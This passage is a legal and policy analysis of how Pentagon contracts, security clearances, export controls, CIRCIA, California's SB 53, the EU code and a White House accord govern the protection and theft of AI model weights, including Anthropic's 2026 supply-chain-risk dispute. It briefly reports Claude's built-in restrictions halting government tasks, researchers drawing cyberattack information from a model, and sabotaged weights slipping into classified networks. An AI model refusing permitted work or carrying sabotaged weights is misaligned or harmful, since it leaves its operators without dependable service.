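Many real deployments probably fall between these cases. OpenAI's embedded engineers and its control over monitoring suggest that its staff help run the model even if another company owns the servers. Prompts on a classified network are often classified, and so are logs that repeat them. OpenAI couldn't send those logs to its ordinary security team, so it would need cleared people and tools inside the network. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also had engineers who could monitor queries to Claude Gov.

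The table assumes that the developer has no other classified work. "Host" means another company that runs the classified system.

| Event | Developer runs the system | Host runs it with help from the developer's cleared staff | Host runs it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder enters the classified system | Developer reports to DCSA | Host reports to DCSA, and the developer probably must too if it learns that classified information may be lost | Host reports to DCSA |
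| A stranger presses one of the developer's cleared engineers for information | Developer reports to DCSA | Developer reports to DCSA | Does not arise, as the developer has no cleared engineers |
| A foreign investor gains material influence over the developer | Developer reports to DCSA | Developer reports to DCSA | No report under this rule |
| Signs of foreign espionage appear at the developer's commercial offices | Developer reports to the FBI, with a copy to DCSA | The same | No report under this rule |
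| An intruder enters a commercial cluster with no Pentagon information, and nothing suggests espionage | No report under this rule | The same | The same |

The Pentagon may also run the servers itself. Contractors' employees at a government site follow the site's security procedures, so an embedded engineer who notices a problem would normally first tell the command's security office. The engineer's employer still has to supervise its own staff.

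### What is public about the developers' clearances

None of the four developers has to make its facility clearance public, and the rules discourage doing so. A contractor may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion, although it may advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. It also needs approval before releasing most unclassified information about a classified contract.

But the rules explain only some of the secrecy. Unless officials specifically prohibit it, a company can disclose a classified contract's existence, general subject, type and, usually, total value without asking permission. So the companies in the May 1 announcement probably could have disclosed what kind of agreements they had signed.

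Public evidence about clearances is mostly indirect:

- **OpenAI** says that cleared personnel are involved in its deployment, and its amendment places engineers with military commands. A contractor's employees normally can't see classified information until their employer has a clearance, so OpenAI or its public sector company very probably has at least an interim one.
- **Anthropic** very probably had one too, if Mowshowitz is right that its engineers could monitor queries on classified networks.
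- **Google** agreed in 2025 to give briefings that could take place in classified settings, and it is on the May 1 list. Both make a clearance likely, but neither shows which Google company holds it.
- **xAI** is now part of SpaceX, which has launched classified satellites for years and must have a clearance. That does not automatically cover AIQ Phase LLC, the company that signed the 2025 award, because the government processes parents and subsidiaries separately.

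These inferences are fairly strong but not certain. The regulation lets agency heads grant individuals access outside the program, so a company with a few cleared engineers does not necessarily have a facility clearance. A company with a facility clearance may not have its own classified servers.

### Do the original weights gain any protection?

The copy of a model on a classified network may well be the best-protected one. Only cleared people can use the system, the government has authorized it, and any cyber incident on it must be reported immediately. The weights get this protection because they are on the same system as classified information, whether or not they are classified themselves.

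None of this applies to the identical file on the developer's commercial servers. Under part 117, information that a company originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it meets the usual test of government ownership, production or control and also incorporates classified information that the company had already seen. A base model that a developer trained with its own money on commercial data fails the second condition, and very probably the first too.

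The Pentagon controls one copy of the weights but not the information in it, because the developer can still sell the same model to anyone, change it or delete its own copies. This weakens the argument a lawyer might make that controlling a copy means "controlling" the weights.

If engineers fine-tune a government version of a model on classified intelligence reports, the new weights may count as *derivatively classified*, meaning that they restate classified information or generate it in a new form. The regulation doesn't mention model weights, but a cautious company would treat the new weights as classified and keep them on authorized systems. The original weights would remain unclassified.

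Deployment also creates a risk of sabotage. Model files move from the developer's ordinary servers into the classified network, and under the 30-day goal they do so often. Someone who altered the weights before a transfer could get a sabotaged model past the network's defenses. Unless a contract sets a higher level, the part 117 baseline for contractors' classified systems is moderate protection for confidentiality but only low protection for integrity (preventing unauthorized changes). That may be reasonable for a system that stores reports, but it seems too weak for one that runs a model that commanders rely on. Even a higher baseline would not secure the developer's ordinary servers.

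The developer's facility clearance may matter more for the original weights than the deployed copy does, because a cleared company must tell the FBI about possible espionage. In the earlier example, clause 252.204-7012 did not require the developer to report the theft of base weights from a research cluster. But if the developer has a clearance, and its logs show that the file went to a server that a foreign intelligence service has used before, it probably has to write to the FBI promptly.

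"Espionage" here seems to include more than spying on classified information, though the company could object that the rule is about classified information. The paragraph covers all of the contractor's locations, and under another part of the regulation, these reports can include activity on unclassified systems. Federal criminal law also uses the term "economic espionage" for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

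If OpenAI had been cleared at the time, this duty would have made it harder to defend the decision not to tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of its forum. A cleared company can still conclude that a hacker is a private individual, but because it must report even *possible* espionage, it would need good grounds for ruling out a foreign government.

The duty applies only to the legal entity that holds the clearance. If only OpenAI Public Sector LLC is cleared, OpenAI could argue that the parent company's research cluster is not one of the LLC's locations. The government can require the parent to get a clearance too, or let it formally exclude itself from classified information. Anthropic signed its award in its own name, and if it also holds its clearance that way, the same argument would be much harder to make.

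Even where the duty applies, it requires a report only after something has gone wrong. It sets no security standard for the cluster, and section 393 does not give the Pentagon a right to examine the cluster for stolen commercial weights.

When a contract ends, the contractor must return the government's classified material or get permission to keep it for longer than two years. These provisions protect the government's information, so a developer must rely on its agreement to have its own weights erased from a host's servers. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 replacing Claude on classified networks, but neither it nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly what happened to the copies of the weights there.

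## February to December 2026: Anthropic's break with the Pentagon and rules that need no contract

Most of the Pentagon's security rules apply to a developer only because it signed an agreement. In March 2026, after a dispute over what the military could do with Claude Gov, the department canceled its agreements with Anthropic. Claude Gov was then the only large language model working on the department's classified networks. The cancellation shows which security duties continue after a contract ends.

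### Two limits on use

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Tillipman, the company said its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. The January strategy memo then required "any lawful use" terms, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

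The Pentagon argued that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes", Vincent reports. In court, it made a more practical case. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Officers have good reason not to depend on a model that might refuse a task halfway through an operation.

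On February 27, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave existing users six months to phase it out.

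The formal notice followed on March 4. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the court that the department was also requiring it to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

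The removal took longer than that and was still unfinished on September 10, although the work on Palantir's systems had moved months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The public record doesn't show what terms governed Claude's security between the cancellation and the end of its use.

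### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.)

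Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The act lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and exclude it from subcontracts for the agency's work, a much narrower power than Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity. The agency must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

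The court refused to suspend the designation in April, during the war with Iran, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The act's definition includes the risk that someone may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this requires bad intent, as when a foreign supplier hides a back door in a router. The majority held that it does not, because to "manipulate" can simply mean to control, and to "deny" can mean to decline to grant something.

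Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of threat the law was written to stop (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems closer to what Congress intended, since the surrounding words in the statute describe sabotage and malicious functions. The majority relied on dictionary meanings and gave the Pentagon more deference on security.

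The California ruling was still in effect after the appeals decision, so only one of the two designations remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the appeals decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was pending in mid-November.

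Anthropic's exclusion is the harshest penalty that any of the four developers has faced under procurement law. It had nothing to do with how well the company guards its weights, and the majority's reasons for upholding it did not include a stolen model, a poorly protected server or a late incident report.

The ruling could still affect security terms. Suppose a developer that hosts a model for a military command wants the right to shut it down for 48 hours if an intruder may have accessed the weights. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could describe that right as a risk that the developer will "deny" the use of the product. A ban over such a modest term is unlikely, because the Pentagon would have to show that no milder measure would work. But a developer's lawyers might now hesitate to ask for the right.

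### What ends with an agreement

Procurement contracts have standard clauses on termination and disputes. Tillipman notes that prototype agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so termination rights and remedies exist only if the parties negotiated them. Wording about which security duties continue after the agreement ends also exists only if they negotiated it. The published accounts of Anthropic's agreement don't include such terms, so what follows is partly inferred from the Pentagon's general rules.

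Some duties clearly end when the agreement does. The company no longer has to brief the Pentagon, join exercises or forecast the risks of its future models. Once it stops providing a cloud service, it has no new incidents in that service to report. Any special promise it had made to protect its base weights would normally end too, unless the agreement provided otherwise.

If the Pentagon cancels an agreement while the developer still has the 500 controlled maintenance questions on a server, however, the questions remain controlled. Clause 252.204-7012 has no end date, so the safer reading is that a company bound by it must protect the files and report break-ins for as long as it keeps them. With a prototype agreement, a lawyer could argue that the duty ended with the agreement. The company can avoid that argument by returning or destroying the files and keeping a record that it did so.

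This is harder with a model. If engineers tuned the weights on those questions, deleting the questions doesn't remove what the model learned from them. A company whose tuned weights count as controlled would have to keep guarding them or delete them, even though it might want to sell the same model to another agency.

The duty to preserve evidence also probably outlasts the agreement. If a company reported a break-in on February 20, 2026, it had to keep images of the affected systems until May 21. A cancellation on March 4 would not obviously shorten that period, because the duty arose while the agreement was in force and the Pentagon could still need the images to assess the damage.

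Secrecy obligations last longest. Employees with clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement with no expiry date, and criminal laws on classified information apply even to people who never signed anything. Liability for false statements also continues. An insider normally has six years, and in some circumstances up to ten, to bring a False Claims Act case over a security score the company reported during the contract.

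A facility clearance can outlast one contract, but the government can end it when a company no longer needs access to classified information. If Anthropic held a clearance and lost it, it also lost the duty to report possible espionage to the FBI. Of the existing Pentagon rules, that one is the most likely to require a report when someone steals base weights. Anthropic would probably still report such a theft to the FBI voluntarily.

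### What happens to the weights

The cancellation changed little about the security of Anthropic's master copies. No known term of the award protected them, and the company's own measures, such as limits on outgoing data, never depended on the Pentagon.

A developer can lose its contract before it regains control of the copies of its model weights on classified networks. Fewer copies make the developer safer, so it benefits if the companies hosting them erase them, but it may not be able to insist. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

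The government lost some influence over Anthropic's security when the Pentagon excluded the company. Once the Pentagon carries out Section 1513, the section will bind only companies with an agreement, so it would not apply directly to Anthropic while the exclusion lasts. Anthropic could also lose access to the Pentagon's voluntary program for sharing threat information if it no longer has a system with covered defense information. Foreign intelligence services have at least as much reason as before to steal Anthropic's models, so the Pentagon had strong security reasons to keep the company under its rules.

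### Is procurement a weak way to govern AI?

Tillipman argues that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", in which the government and individual companies negotiate rules on surveillance and weapons that Congress should set. These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and no legislature debates them. If a model reaches the military inside another company's platform, the important terms may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies. When the parties disagree, the government interprets the terms first and acts on its interpretation, while the developer waits months or years for a remedy, usually money.

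She also argues that terms change easily. OpenAI announced new wording on domestic surveillance within days of signing its February agreement, after a public backlash rather than a formal review. She considers termination a weak safeguard too, because it withdraws the technology only after the disputed use has happened.

Her argument concerns limits on military use, and only some of it applies equally well to security. Delay is less of a problem for security duties because the Pentagon wants them enforced and can withhold payment or decline an option without waiting for a court. But the limited reach of contracts is a bigger problem, since a foreign government can steal from whichever developer has the weakest defenses, and that company may have no agreement with the Pentagon.

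The best argument for using contracts is that they work quickly and don't require Congress to agree. OpenAI negotiated its classified deal in about three days, while a framework that Congress ordered in December 2025 still isn't public. An agreements officer can write one sentence requiring two people to approve any copy of a base model's weights. If the company is willing, that duty can take effect the same day, without a dispute over whether the Pentagon has "acquired" the model or whether weights are controlled information. The Pentagon can also try a requirement on four companies, learn what it costs them and drop it if it doesn't work, which is difficult with a statute.

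This reply is convincing about how a duty can be created, but less convincing about how it can last. Anthropic was a willing firm for years, and its agreements still ended over a dispute unrelated to security. If a duty to protect model weights can end that way, it is useful as a trial or a supplement but too fragile to be the main protection, because a foreign state may want the weights for as long as the company exists.

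Rules outside contracts have their own problems, though. Some last only until an official withdraws them, and others take years to start.

### The June 2026 export directive

The fastest of these instruments was an order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a smaller group. On June 12, Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

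*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information on conducting a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other capable models could find the same weakness. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, which was the fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models.

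The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for specific exports. Mayer Brown (2026) lists two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that Commerce can apply to individual companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that the order had no interagency review and needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), addressed to Lutnick, described the order as a significant new use of these powers that raised questions for the whole industry.

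Lawyers disagree about whether a developer "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, a question the Harvard Law Review calls unsettled. Sending model weights abroad is a simpler case because it is much like exporting any other software. The controls also covered "deemed" exports, in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, would have needed a license to work on Fable 5.

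The directive therefore limited who could have the weights but set no security requirements for Anthropic, such as encrypting the file or watching for intruders. Export control law generally encourages companies to disclose their own violations but doesn't require it, and a theft by hackers is probably not the victim's violation anyway.

The Commerce letter could have had a larger effect through clause 252.204-7012, which has mostly not applied to commercial weights because no law controlled them. If Commerce sent the same kind of letter about a model that OpenAI uses for the Pentagon, a lawyer could argue that its weights had become covered defense information. OpenAI would then have to secure the servers storing them and report break-ins. Nobody had reason to test this in June, because the Pentagon had already canceled its contracts with Anthropic.

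In late June, Commerce eased the controls by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations and to foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on June 30 that neither model needed a license any longer, which ended the controls after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with new safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model.

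Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). These promises address what customers might get a model to do, but not someone copying the weights.

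### The federal incident reporting rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is slower but potentially much more useful. It will require companies in critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and to report ransom payments within 24 hours of making them.

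The duty is not yet in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules. CISA held town halls in June to gather more views, and these offered clues to the final text, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*.

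Whether the rule will apply to AI developers depends on that text. The act applies to covered companies in 16 sectors, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* explains. AI is not one of those sectors, but information technology and the defense industry are. The 2024 proposal would have covered most companies in those sectors above small-business size, along with any contractor that must report under clause 252.204-7012. All four developers would very probably be covered under that version.

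The proposal also counted a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's own systems as a reportable incident, regardless of whose information they held. The theft of an unreleased model from a cluster with no Pentagon data would fit that definition well. CIRCIA could therefore close the largest gap in the Pentagon's reporting rules, though it would not require anyone to secure the cluster.

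Until the rule takes effect, a developer can report a theft to CISA voluntarily, and federal law can protect what it submits from disclosure. CISA's new reporting form, released on November 9, includes a question about whether an insider was involved, which is useful for reporting weight theft.

### California's SB 53 and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers model weights. It applies to *frontier developers*, defined as those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff.

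This covers the research models that the Pentagon's rules leave out, but each company chooses its own level of protection. A company could comply by announcing that it defends against criminals but makes no promise about foreign governments, and then doing what it announced. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for any of the four companies. The computing threshold may also miss some strong models, since better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations.

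SB 53's reporting duty is weaker than its section on frameworks. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a government could copy a model and use it for years without the developer having to report the theft. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a Pentagon agreement could override it.

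The European Union goes further on theft. Its AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models sold there, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The EU's 2025 code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security.

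The code requires a company to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state attackers, roughly RAND's level three. The suggested measures include encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every device that holds a copy. These are close to RAND's recommendations and much more specific to AI than anything in NIST SP 800-171. A company must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its weights were stolen in a serious breach.

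Signing the code was voluntary, but the act itself is binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The act excludes AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. It probably wouldn't cover a government version sold only to the Pentagon, but it would cover the base model if the developer also sells that model in Europe.

### The White House accord

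On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These six companies include all four recipients of the 2025 awards, since SpaceX now owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

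One advantage of the accord over a defense contract is that it covers Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded. It could also bring back outside checks a few months after the Pentagon suspended them for contractors. If the January standards require auditors to test whether engineers can copy weights without approval, the audits could find real weaknesses. They would find few if auditors only had to check that a safety team exists. The accord is also voluntary, so a company can leave it without breaking the law.

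### One theft under five rules

| Rule | Does it cover weights? | Who must report a theft? | How fast? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export directive | Yes, it restricted sending or showing them to foreign nationals | Nobody | No deadline | Withdrawn on June 30 |
| CIRCIA | Probably for reporting, but it sets no security standard | Covered companies, to CISA | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Final rule not yet in force |
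| California's SB 53 | Yes, through a framework the company writes itself | Frontier developers, to the state, if the theft results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| EU code of practice | Yes, with suggested security measures | Companies that signed, to the AI Office | Five days for a serious breach | In force through the AI Act |
| White House accord | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | No duty announced | No deadline | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31 |

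In the earlier example, a developer discovers on a Monday that someone has copied its strongest unreleased model from a research cluster with no Pentagon data. Clause 252.204-7012 does not require the company to report the theft. If CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule were in force, the company would have to tell CISA by Thursday. It would have to tell California only if someone was hurt.

The European deadline would fall on Saturday if the code applies to a model not yet on sale. That is uncertain, because the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, but the code expects companies to manage risks throughout development. If the stolen model were already on sale in Europe, the AI Office would have a fairly clear right to a report within five days, while no general US rule would yet require the developer to tell a federal agency.
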